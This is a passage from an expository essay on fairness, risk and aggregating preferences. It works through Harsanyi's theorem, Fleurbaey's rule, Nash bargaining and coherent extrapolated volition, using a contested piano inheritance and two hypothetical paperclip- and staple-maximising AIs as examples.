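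Public officials can have both roles. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Screening would have helped the women who would otherwise have died early of undetected cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think doctors shouldn't recommend a test against a patient's expected interest, but that the officials also had a duty to consider who would end up worst off. The officials could, for example, have moved money from other services to make screening more accurate, even if this made each woman's overall prospects slightly worse.

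### Utilities of the dead

The case for respecting prospects is stronger when there are many choices. Suppose the aunt left a hundred items, and the utilities from them add up. For each item, the executor can toss a coin or take a dealer's offer worth 0.45 to each heir. Taking every offer gives each heir 45, while tossing for every item gives each an average of 50, and usually between 40 and 60. The executor takes all hundred offers if she applies the square-root rule to each item separately, but she tosses for everything if she applies it to the final totals, because their expected equivalent is about 49.9, which is more than 45.

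She should therefore apply the rule to people's whole lives. But then she needs to know a lot about those lives, including the lives of some people her decision can't affect. Suppose she counts the aunt as a third person and has to choose between the auction and the dealer's offer.

| The aunt's utility | Auction | Dealer's offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 | Auction |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.61 | Offer |

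If the dead aunt had a good life, the executor turns down a gamble that both heirs want, because losing it would leave them far worse off than she was. The executor could ignore the dead, but then her ranking of the same options could change when somebody dies, which Fleurbaey regards as a serious failure of rationality.

One might hope to solve the problem by adding another small part of Pareto: if some people share exactly the same risk and everyone else faces none, society follows the preferences of those who bear the risk. But Fleurbaey shows that this conflicts with state dominance and a dislike of unequal outcomes. Consider three options:

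- Alice gets 4.01 or 0.01 with even chances, and Bob gets 2.
- Both get 2.
- Both get 2.99 or both get 0.99, with even chances.

Alice expects 2.01 from the first option, so society must prefer it to the second. Both heirs expect only 1.99 from the third, so society must prefer the second to the third. But an egalitarian should prefer 2.99 for each heir to 4.01 for Alice and 2 for the other, and 0.99 for each to 0.01 for Alice and 2 for the other. The third option is then better than the first however the coin lands, which contradicts the other two rankings.

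In general, anyone who accepts state dominance and this extra condition must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of expected utilities. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) requires only that the utilities of the dead do not affect the ranking. Fleurbaey's rule must then either be utilitarian or have a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of concern about inequality, but only if people's utilities stay within certain limits.

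### Why a fair toss counts for nothing

Giving the piano to either Alice or Bob has an equally distributed equivalent of 0.25. The toss yields one of these outcomes, so it is worth 0.25 as well. The executor, who wanted to be fair, therefore has no reason to toss the coin. Mongin and Pivato note that this may satisfy someone who cares only about final equality, but it does not answer Diamond's objection.

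Fleurbaey answers, as Broome does, that if a fair chance matters, the utilities should already include it. Suppose the executor credits the loser of a fair toss with 0.1 for having had a chance. The toss then ends with utilities of 1 and 0.1, which have an equivalent of 0.43. That is much better than the 0.25 from an outright gift, but slightly worse than the dealer's offer. If the credit were more than about 0.12, she would toss the coin. In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber develop rules in which final welfare can depend on earlier prospects and on what might have happened instead.

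The size of the credit depends on why equal chances are fair. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take two explanations from the philosopher David Wasserman. On the "prophylactic" view, a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism, so an executor whom everybody knows to be impartial doesn't need one. On the "distributive" view, it is fair because it gives each person an equal share of something valuable, a chance. Once Bob has lost, the chance adds nothing to his well-being, but having had it still makes his loss less unfair.

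Crediting Bob in this way brings back the impossible lotteries of Broome's approach. Fleurbaey's proof requires society to rank every combination of utilities and coin results, including those in which Bob is certain to lose but still gets credit for a fair chance.

### Judging before or after the coin lands

An egalitarian who looks at expected utilities prefers the coin toss to the dealer's offer, because the toss gives each person 0.5 and the offer gives each 0.45. Once the coin has landed, one person has 1 and the other has 0, and the same egalitarian may wish she had taken the offer. Myerson called this dependence on the time of judgment the "timing effect". Someone who adds up utilities prefers the toss both before and after the coin lands, because its total is 1 and the offer's is 0.9.

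We have seen Myerson's theorem that, among rules that always select a Pareto-optimal result, only utilitarian ones are unaffected by the timing of the decision. A second theorem allows timing to matter, as long as deciding early never leaves anyone with worse prospects than waiting. If removing options that society wouldn't have chosen also makes no difference, the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Maximizing the product of utilities is neither, so under that rule deciding early must sometimes leave someone with worse prospects than waiting.

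Fleurbaey's rule avoids the timing effect by always evaluating options as though the coin had already landed, so it recommends accepting the dealer's offer both before and after the toss. The alternative, as with the cottage, is to choose a policy by people's prospects and keep to it, which gives each heir an extra 0.05 in expectation.

### Rewarding both equal chances and equal outcomes

Public institutions pursue both equal outcomes and equal chances. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that American law usually requires equal treatment in the final result, so people with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal tax. But random tax audits and jury service give people only equal chances of different treatment, as did the Vietnam draft lottery. Randomised medical trials must do the same, since we would learn nothing from them if everyone received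 the same treatment.

Grant and colleagues show that, with at least three people and sufficiently varied preferences, only utilitarian rules belong both to Fleurbaey's family and to the family that transforms expected utilities. A real compromise therefore has to lie outside both families.

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed one in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* in 1997. Their "min-of-means" rule uses a list of weightings, each of which divides a total weight of 1 among the heirs and the results of the coin. A lottery's value is the lowest weighted average that any weighting on the list gives it. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the rule with these four:

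| Weighting | Alice, heads | Alice, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If Alice gets the piano outright, she has it whatever the coin shows, so the four averages are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The option is worth the lowest of these, 0.3. The toss gives the piano to Alice on heads and to Bob on tails, so the averages are 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, and the toss is worth 0.4. The auction averages 0.5 under every weighting, so it is worth 0.5.

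One could also average two valuations of a lottery, one based on people's prospects and the other on its outcomes, as Saito's brothers do in their own preferences. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, give axioms for uncertain incomes that require society's valuation to lie strictly between these two. Their version of Pareto applies only if people are unanimous both before and after the uncertainty is resolved, so it doesn't require the executor to toss the coin instead of taking the dealer's offer.

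Here are the results, with square-root equivalents in the first three rows.

| Rule | Gift to Alice | Toss | Auction | Dealer's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent of expected utilities | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Expected equivalent (Fleurbaey) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Average of the two | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Min-of-means | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Both compromises rank the toss above a gift and below the dealer's offer, as many people probably would. Fleurbaey objects that a weighted average has the drawbacks of each rule it combines. It violates state dominance by ranking the toss above a gift to either heir, and ex ante Pareto by ranking the offer above the toss. Min-of-means violates both here too. An executor who uses either rule must also explain, like Machina's mother, why she doesn't toss again when Alice wins.

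This objection won't trouble someone who already thinks that both principles are wrong in exactly these cases. But they have to decide how much each kind of equality matters, and the axioms don't determine that. If the executor gives prospects more than 80 per cent of the weight in the average, the toss ranks above the offer. Mongin and Pivato likewise find it unclear how to choose the weightings for min-of-means.

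Some people would add a third concern, which is how closely people's fortunes move together. The auction comes first or joint first under every rule in the table, but it may leave both heirs with nothing. *An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations* treats such a "shared destiny" as attractive and adds a term for it. Others consider a shared loss especially bad, and avoiding one can conflict with giving people equal chances. If one of two workers does a job that is certain to kill whoever does it, exactly one dies. If they share the work so that each has an independent 50% chance of dying, their risks are equal, but there is a one-in-four chance that both die.

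The decision analyst Ralph Keeney described this conflict in 1980 for independent risks. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) extends it to cases in which the planner knows each person's risk but not how the risks depend on one another. If the two workers face equal risks, their fates might be opposite, so that exactly one dies, or identical, so that both live or both die. If one particular worker is certain to die, there is no such uncertainty. The paper proves that the conflict also arises for many ways of combining individual harms besides adding them up.

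Fleurbaey would still accept the shared risk. In his view, a disaster that strikes everyone seems especially bad mainly because it might prevent later generations from existing, and a planner can account for that directly by counting those generations' utilities too.

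## Guarantees that nobody ends up with worse prospects

Bob might accept unequal results, and even unequal chances, but still refuse an arrangement that leaves him with worse prospects than he had without it. He can make this complaint without comparing himself to Alice. He needs only a baseline, which is the expected utility he would have if there were no agreement. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point. If person i's baseline is dᵢ, the guarantee permits a lottery p only when

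EUᵢ(p) ≥ dᵢ for every person i.

The Pareto conditions don't imply this guarantee. They apply only when people agree, whereas the guarantee lets any one person veto what everybody else wants. Nobody has a veto under a weighted sum, because a large enough gain for Alice can outweigh any loss to Bob.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai's 2008 message about two AIs and a locked safe begins with a different pair, who needn't disagree about the odds. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe within reach becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they wreck everything in a war or convert half each. Dai had earlier suggested that two AIs in this position might build a third to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, and give it everything they own. But with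 equal weights the new AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, however small the difference, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.

Dai returned to the example in the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, this time with a threshold of 90 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of success for each AI if they fight. Suppose a merged AI would have a 90 per cent chance of success if it tried to make paperclips, and an 88 per cent chance if it tried to make staples.

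| | Paperclip AI's expected utility | Staple AI's expected utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Merge and make paperclips | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Merge and make staples | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Merge and toss a fair coin | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

With equal weights, the merged AI is certain to make paperclips. The staple AI's chance of success falls from 30 per cent to zero, so it would rather fight than merge.

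Let t be the probability that the merged AI tries to make paperclips. The paperclip AI's expected utility is then 0.9t, which must be at least 0.3, so t must be at least 1/3. The staple AI's expected utility is 0.88(1 − t), which must also be at least 0.3, so t can be at most about 0.66. The guarantee therefore requires a lottery with t in this range. If lotteries were impossible, only the fight would satisfy the guarantee.

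No pair of weights makes a lottery in that range the only best choice. As t goes from 0 to 1, the expected utilities trace a straight line from (0, 0.88) to (0.9, 0), and this line is the whole Pareto frontier. As with the piano, every point on the line ties at one ratio of weights, here when the paperclip AI's weight is about 0.978 times the staple AI's. Any other ratio makes one of the ends the best choice. An AI with exactly the tying weights could pick a permitted lottery, but it would be just as willing to skip the lottery and make paperclips. If it then learned that the paperclip plan would work with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9, it would skip the lottery and make staples.

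As Dai pointed out, an AI that respects the guarantee has to prefer the lottery to both sure plans, and no expected-utility maximiser can do that. This is the same conflict as with the piano, but here neither AI cares about fair procedures. The staple AI wants a lottery because it can do better by fighting than by accepting the paperclip plan.

This matters for one common defence of the VNM axioms. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people, and argues that a coin toss appeals to us for reasons we should set aside. People may enjoy being treated alike, a toss is the obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from choosing a favourite. Fairness could instead mean considering each side's interests equally and then deciding. Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its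 arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. This is a good reply to someone who likes coin tosses for their own sake, but the staple AI would still demand a lottery after setting aside all three reasons. People also usually agree to arbitration without knowing who will win, so they too may have accepted something like a lottery.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The guarantee alone permits very lopsided agreements. With a 34 per cent chance of paperclips, the paperclip AI's chance of success rises from 30 to 30.6 per cent, while the staple AI's rises to 58 per cent. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to bargains like this in the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post about combining people's wishes. He would refuse a trade that gave a paperclip maximiser a star's worth of paperclips for every small, flourishing creature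 on the other side, even if the trade improved on the baseline. One suggestion was to compare gains by the amount of matter each side gets to use. Mennen asked why a tiny weight on the paperclip maximiser wouldn't solve the problem. On a straight frontier like the one above, a tiny weight would give the maximiser nothing, so it would fight.

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known way to choose among the permitted agreements in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible point that satisfies the guarantee and has the largest product of gains over the baseline. It is the product rule we met with the couple who might move to California, with each person's zero now fixed by what they would get without an agreement. For the two AIs, the product is

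(0.9t − 0.3) × [0.88(1 − t) − 0.3].

The first factor is zero when t is 1/3, and the second is zero when t is about 0.659. Both factors are linear, so their product peaks halfway between these values, and the solution is for the merged AI to try to make paperclips with probability t ≈ 0.496. This gives the paperclip AI a 44.7 per cent chance of success and the staple AI a 44.3 per cent chance.

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The choice must be Pareto-optimal, and it must treat people alike when their positions are symmetrical. It can't depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility scale. Finally, if some of the options that weren't chosen disappear and the baseline stays the same, the choice must stay the same too. For two people who can use lotteries, the argument goes like this:

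1. Measure everyone's utility as a gain over the baseline, and find the permitted point with the largest product of gains. Choose units so that this point is (1, 1).
2. No permitted point has a total gain of more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that point, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1.
3. Add every other pair of non-negative gains with a total of at most 2. The enlarged set is symmetrical, so the first two conditions select (1, 1).
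4. Take the added points away again. Since (1, 1) is still available, the last condition requires the same choice.

The third condition means that the solution never needs to compare one person's utility with another's. This helps with a dispute described by Nalebuff (2019), who asks why people should split the gains from a deal equally when they could just as well split the sacrifices equally. A person's sacrifice is the difference between the most they could have hoped for and what they get. To see how the two splits differ, suppose staples are much harder to make, and the staple plan works only 60 per cent of the time. The permitted lotteries then give paperclips a chance of between 1/3 and 1/2. The paperclip AI can get at most 0.45 and the staple AI at most 0.40.

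| Rule | Chance of trying paperclips | Paperclip AI | Staple AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 40% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Nash | 41.7% | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| Equal sacrifices | 43.3% | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Nalebuff finds it hard to justify choosing equal gains over equal sacrifices, or the reverse, and cites an experiment in which people came closer to equal sacrifices. When the frontier is straight, there is no need to choose between them, because Nash's solution gives each AI half of the most it could have gained, so each also gives up half.

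Nash's solution violates independence because it can rank a lottery strictly above both of its outcomes. Peitler gives an example in which the violation doesn't depend on anyone getting nothing. Two people can choose between gains of (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), with nothing better available. Without lotteries, the two options tie under Nash's solution, since the product of the gains is 0.6 in both. If they can toss a coin between the options, each person has an expected gain of 0.8. The product is then 0.64, so the solution ranks the toss above both options.

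Peitler instead proposes removing every option that leaves somebody below the baseline, scaling each person's utility from 0 at the baseline to 1 at their best remaining option, and maximising the total. This rule respects the guarantee and satisfies the VNM axioms within any one bargaining problem. But for the original pair of AIs, every permitted lottery has a total of 1, so the rule ranks all of them equally, from 33 to 66 per cent, including the ends, where one AI gains nothing by merging. The scales also change with the baseline and the options. Peitler accepts this, and doesn't require the same preferences to explain the choice in every problem. A single AI facing many problems would need a further rule to set its weights.

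### When a weighted sum is enough

Mennen thought the guarantee unreasonable for AIs whose utilities jump from 0 to 1, which prevents compromise, and expected that people, given time to reflect, would not have such utilities. Suppose instead that each AI's utility is the square root of the share of the universe it gets. If the paperclip AI gets a share s, their utilities are √s and √(1 − s), and the frontier is a quarter of a circle. With equal weights, the merged AI now has one best option, which gives each AI half the universe and a utility of 0.71. It can keep both of them above a baseline of 0.3 with any weights that differ by a factor of less than about 3.2. It doesn't need to flip a coin, and it can satisfy all the VNM axioms.

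On a smoothly curved frontier, the Nash solution maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is one divided by their gain, so we need to know the solution before we can calculate the weights. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) considers agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but might cooperate because they reason alike. To reach a Pareto-optimal result, they must all maximise the same weighted sum. Treutlein argues that they should choose a bargain first and derive the weights from it, because weights set by a general method such as variance scaling can leave some of them worse off than if they hadn't cooperated.

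Straight frontiers can also arise among people, not just AIs with strange goals. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that the frontier becomes straight if people have enough of some resource that each values in proportion to its amount, and can pay one another with it. Suppose the piano is worth $900 to Alice and $880 to Bob, and that each can expect to end up with $300 if they go to court. The executor can give Alice the piano and have her pay Bob. Whatever the payment, their gains in dollars add up to $900, so the frontier is a straight line. The Nash solution is for Alice to pay $450, which leaves each of them $150 better off than they could expect to be if they went to court.

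Using money makes a lottery unnecessary, but the conflict with Harsanyi's premises remains. If dollars to each heir get equal weight, every payment is equally good. With any other weights, the best option is to give everything to one heir. Suppose the executor instead strictly prefers the $450 payment to both extremes. Alice and Bob would each find an even chance of the two extremes as good as the $450 payment, so by Pareto indifference the executor must too. She then ranks a lottery above both of its outcomes, which violates expected utility theory.

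### Tossing the coin before building the agent

If the two AIs need a lottery, perhaps they can hold it before they merge, by tossing a weighted coin and then building an ordinary expected-utility maximiser for the winner. A commenter on Mennen's post credits Yudkowsky with the idea of making an AI's utility function depend on a coin toss. A 49.6 per cent chance of a paperclip maximiser and a 50.4 per cent chance of a staple maximiser give the two AIs the same prospects as the Nash solution, and the agent they build has no preference for lotteries.

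Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to LessWrong, set out three steps by which merging AIs could reach any point on their frontier:

1. Give the new agent a weighted sum of their utilities. This reaches every point that some set of weights makes the only best choice.
2. Add a rule for ties, such as "maximise the sum, and if several options tie, pick the one that the first AI likes best". This reaches some points at the ends of straight parts.
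3. Choose at random between agents of these kinds. This reaches the remaining points on the straight parts.

The second step matters when a curved part of the frontier joins a straight part smoothly, without a corner. For example, a frontier might run straight from (0, 2) to (1, 1) and then follow a circle down to about (1.41, 0). With equal weights, every point on the straight part ties. Slightly more weight on the first AI selects a point on the curve just beyond (1, 1), and slightly more on the second selects (0, 2). So no weights alone select (1, 1), but equal weights do if ties are broken in the first AI's favor. If there are only finitely many outcomes, every straight part ends in corners that some weights select, so the second step is unnecessary.

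The winner's agent should also give some weight to the loser. Suppose a second region of the universe turns out to exist, as large as the first, and filling either region would satisfy either AI. An agent that cares only about paperclips would have no reason to fill the second region with staples after filling the first with paperclips. An agent that gave staples a weight of 1 per cent would have a reason, and would still make paperclips first.

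Dai found this kind of merger technically workable but unsatisfying. The two AIs still violate independence, although the agent they build doesn't. If the agent later has to divide something unforeseen between them, it will follow its weights, and on a straight frontier it will give everything to one of them.

### Holding the loser to the result

Suppose the staple AI loses the toss while it still controls its own factories and weapons. Keeping to the agreement gives it almost nothing, and fighting gives it a 30 per cent chance of success, so it fights. The paperclip AI would do the same if it lost. Both can foresee this, so they expect no more from the toss than from the war it was meant to prevent.

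Machina's mother could tell Benjamin that he had had his chance, and she could enforce the result because she held the treat. Nobody can do this for the AIs, so they must hand all their resources to a device that both have inspected before it tosses a coin that both trust. The device then builds the winner's agent. By the time the staple AI learns that it has lost, it has already given up the resources it would need to fight the result.

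This requires each AI to check that the other has handed over everything and that the device will do what they agreed. Two programs with short, readable code and explicit utility functions might manage it. Checking is much harder if one of them is a large neural network whose goals nobody can determine by inspecting it, and harder still for two countries. People who can't check such things may prefer an arrangement in which both sides keep some power, even if it wastes some of the possible gains.

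The coin also has to be unpredictable to everyone who could back out. In the exchange on Mennen's post, Mennen suggested that an AI acting for everybody could leave some people worse off, as long as nobody could tell beforehand who they would be. Dai agreed, but thought this had to hold even for someone who knew every detail of the AI's design. Otherwise people would study the design and try to shut the project down if they found they would lose.

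### The slaveholder's baseline

A commenter on the same post raised a moral objection to the guarantee. Suppose a kidnapper has enslaved someone and gets much of his utility from doing so. Freeing the victim would lower the kidnapper's utility from, say, 0.8 to 0.5 and raise the victim's from 0.1 to 0.9. The total would rise from 0.9 to 1.4, but the guarantee forbids this unless somebody compensates the kidnapper. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

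Mennen accepted the objection and was willing to leave some agents worse off if they wanted to do that kind of thing to others. Dai replied that it depends on what the guarantee is for. If the people who build an AI want to do good, they can have it act on their own concern for others and don't need to offer the kidnapper anything. But if the AI is the product of a bargain, anyone with the power to stop the project needs a reason not to, and the builders don't get to decide who has that power.

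Both of them seem to be right, which is a problem for the guarantee as a principle of fairness. If the reason for the guarantee is to secure cooperation, it applies only to people who could cause trouble. The kidnapper may be able to cause trouble and the victim probably can't, so the victim could even end up with less than 0.1. If the reason is that everyone is owed the guarantee, it treats whatever the kidnapper has taken as his own.

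Mennen also worried that an AI with a built-in guarantee would depend too much on the status quo. An AI switched on the day before the kidnapping would have to protect the victim's freedom, but one switched on the day after would have to protect the kidnapper's gains, even though the people, their preferences and the available futures could be almost identical. Mennen expected an AI acting for actual people to leave nobody worse off in practice, but preferred not to make this a fixed requirement.

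One could measure the guarantee from a better baseline, such as what people would have if nobody had wronged anyone. This solves the kidnapper problem, but it requires a theory of what counts as a wrong, and people who disagree about what counts will disagree about the baseline. Other baselines, such as the prospects people would have if a randomly chosen person decided everything, ignore what people actually have. Someone who could get more by fighting may reject any of these baselines.

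### Improving one's baseline

If an agreement depends on what people would get without it, they have a reason to change what they would get without it. Suppose the paperclip AI builds weapons before the talks begin, which raises its chance of success in a war from 30 to 40 per cent and lowers the staple AI's from 30 to 10. The Nash solution now gives paperclips a probability of 66.5 per cent, so under the agreement the paperclip AI's chance of success rises from 44.7 to 59.9 per cent and the staple AI's falls from 44.3 to 29.4. The agreement still satisfies the guarantee, but the staple AI is slightly worse off than it would have been in a war if nobody had built weapons.

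In 1953 Nash extended the bargaining theory to include such moves. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and these commitments set the baseline, called the threat point. If both AIs arm and each ends up with a 15 per cent chance in a war, the solution hardly moves from 49.6 per cent, and the resources spent on arming are wasted. Treutlein shows that a bargain measured from the threat point can be worse than a Nash equilibrium, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do. So a guarantee offers little protection unless the parties also agree on which baseline to use.

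The same incentive can lead someone to block an improvement that helps everybody. Suppose the AIs could make war less destructive before the talks, raising the paperclip AI's chance in a war to 31 per cent and the staple AI's to 40 per cent. Both baselines would rise, but the staple AI's would rise much more. The Nash solution would then give the paperclip AI only a 40 per cent chance, so it has a reason to keep war as destructive as it was.

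Bluffing can also work. If the staple AI convinces the other that it would win a war half the time, the solution gives it a 54 per cent chance of success instead of 44. If it claims 60 per cent, no lottery satisfies both guarantees, and the result is a war that it has only a 30 per cent chance of winning. Fixing the baseline at a date before anyone knew about the talks would remove much of the reason to arm, but each party would still have to find out what the other's prospects had been on that date.

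With more than two parties, some can also do better by leaving others out. Suppose a third AI wants drawing pins, and each of the three has a 20 per cent chance of success in a three-way war. If all three merge and draw lots, each has a 30 per cent chance, which satisfies the guarantee. But if any two could easily defeat the third, those two could merge and have a 45 per cent chance each, leaving the third with nothing. However the three divide the total of 90 per cent, some pair gets at most 60 per cent between them and could get the full 90 by breaking away. Treutlein finds the same problem in some cases of cooperation between distant agents, where every agreement that improves on everyone's baseline leaves some group able to do better on its own.

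## How coherent extrapolated volition combines people's wishes

The paperclip and staple AIs have exact utility functions, and either can refuse to merge. Most people couldn't bargain that way with a superintelligent AI, and many of their wishes rest on mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI acting for everyone should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had developed further together. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

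Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to get box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition on harder questions means predicting how he would change with more knowledge and reflection. Harsanyi didn't want to add up people's raw wishes either. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he separated actual preferences from informed ones, and according to *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, he thought the informed ones were what mattered in ethics. CEV idealises people much further than Harsanyi did and combines their wishes differently.

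### From wishes to action

The AI first judges how much it can rely on each extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky used three measures for this. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. Someone might not want a banana if they got one, and complain if they didn't.
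- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. They would accept a short-distance wish as soon as they heard the explanation, but a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to them.

The AI then looks for coherence, which means strong, clear agreement without strong disagreement. Coherence rises with the number of people in favour, the strength of their feelings and how settled their views are. It falls as more people object, though muddled objections count for less. Because this isn't a majority vote, a mild, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might, in Yudkowsky's example, lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent.

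The more coherence the AI finds, the more it may do. Yudkowsky wanted opposition to count for more than support, and he wanted the AI to need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep it out of one. He also wanted a "yes" to lose weight faster than a "no" as the extrapolated selves become more distant from our present ones. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he thought that was probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

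He gave no formula, but we can write a simple one that fits his description. Let a person's voice on a proposed change be the strength of their wish times its clarity, which is a number between 0 and 1 that falls with spread, muddle and distance. The AI makes the change if

(total voice in favour) − k × (total voice against) > c,

where k is greater than 1, because opposition counts for more, and c is higher for narrower aims. Out of a hundred people, sixty with a strength of 1 and a clarity of ½ have a total voice of 30. Ten opponents with a strength of 5 and perfect clarity have 50, so they would win even if k were 1. If k is 2, a strength of 1.6 is enough for them to win.

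### Checking the rule against Harsanyi's premises

In the piano example, let k be 2 and c be 0, and suppose Alice's and Bob's wishes are perfectly clear. The strength of each wish is the change in that person's utility, measured on the original scales from 0 to 1.

| Proposed change | Voice in favour | Voice against | In favour − 2 × against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage to Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice to Bob | 1 | 1 | −1 |
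| Bob to Alice | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Alice to coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Alice to sale | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Sale to Alice | 0.4 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Coin toss to sale | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The ranking is incomplete. The AI won't move the piano from Alice to Bob or from Bob to Alice, even if the new owner would also get a piano stool worth 0.01. If it ranked the two outcomes as equally good, the stool would be enough to make it move the piano. If Alice starts with the piano, she keeps it even when the alternative is the sale, which has a higher total. With the same people and the same wishes, the result depends on who had the piano when the AI started.

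Apart from these gaps, this version of the rule is close to Harsanyi's. Counting losses twice has the same effect as making a change only if it raises the weighted sum for every pair of weights between 1 and 2, because the hardest test gives a weight of 2 to everyone who loses and 1 to everyone who gains. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) generalises the theorem to people and societies that can't always rank their options. Pareto indifference then leads to a set of utilitarian rules instead of a single weighted sum. In our example, transitivity, continuity, independence and strong Pareto all still hold, because the weighted sum for each pair of weights satisfies them.

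Requiring more agreement for narrower aims causes worse problems. Suppose the sale is a narrow aim, so that c is 0.2. Moving from the toss to the sale scores 0.3, which is above c, so the AI sells the piano. Now suppose there is an even chance that the piano will end up in storage whatever the AI does. The score falls to 0.15, which is below c, so the AI no longer chooses the sale. This violates independence, because the chance of storage is the same under both options. It also violates ex ante Pareto, because both heirs still want the sale.

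Clarity also causes problems if people are clearer about some subjects than others. Suppose Alice ranks the lake above the beach and the beach above the city, while Bob ranks the city above the lake and the lake above the beach. If Bob is muddled about the beach and the city, and Alice is muddled about the city and the lake, the AI follows Alice in ranking the beach above the city and Bob in ranking the city above the lake. It also ranks the lake above the beach, as they both do, so its preferences violate transitivity.

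If the weight on each person's wishes varies by subject, the combined result can go against what everyone prefers. In an example from the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150. An AI might count Bob's opinion double on prostate cancer and Alice's double on breast cancer, because each is more likely to be affected by that disease. The prostate cancer cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure 30 + 150 = 180, although both Alice and Bob prefer the breast cancer cure.

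CEV comes closer to meeting Harsanyi's other assumptions. He assumed a fixed list of people, and Yudkowsky started with everyone now alive, who could later vote to include, say, chimpanzees. Harsanyi also assumed that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Mennen suggested that the AI could work out what people would want if they were as well informed about the odds as it was. Dai was less sure that this solves the problem, because ideal reasoners might still start from different beliefs.

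Within two days of writing down his rules about coherence, Yudkowsky decided that they didn't belong at the foundation of CEV. He thought they might make it too hard for people to agree on anything better, so he wanted a strong enough majority to be able to replace the starting rule entirely. But the AI still needs a way to count people's wishes about the new rule, and the programmers have to supply it. *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2020) makes this point about any AI meant to follow society's views. Society has no single view until somebody decides whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them.

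### Must the AI add up utilities?

Mennen thought that the designers of such an AI had no good alternative to a weighted sum of people's utilities, and told readers who dislike adding up utilities to accept it. Mennen's version of Harsanyi's theorem implies that an AI that satisfies the VNM axioms but doesn't maximize a weighted sum could make a choice that everyone rejects.

Mennen applied this to equality as well, arguing that equality is good only because people dislike risk, which their utilities already reflect. If each heir's utility is the square root of the dollars they get, splitting $100 equally gives a total of 14.1, and giving it all to one heir gives 10. An AI that only adds up utilities will split the money equally. If it also had its own preference for equality, it could choose something both heirs oppose.

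The warning is correct for an AI that satisfies the axioms, but Mennen's account of equality is too narrow. If Alice and Bob dislike a gap between their shares, that dislike is also part of their utilities, whatever they think about risk. If neither minded risk or the gap, the AI would be indifferent between splitting the $100 and giving it all to Alice, even though many egalitarians would prefer to split it.

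The result also depends on which preferences the AI adds up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferences about one's own welfare from preferences about what is best overall, and both from the preferences a particular method gets people to express. An example in the comments on Mennen's post shows how adding preferences can go wrong. An egoist cares only about his own welfare, and an altruist cares about the average of his welfare and her own. The sum of their utilities gives his welfare three times the weight of hers, so she loses influence by being generous.

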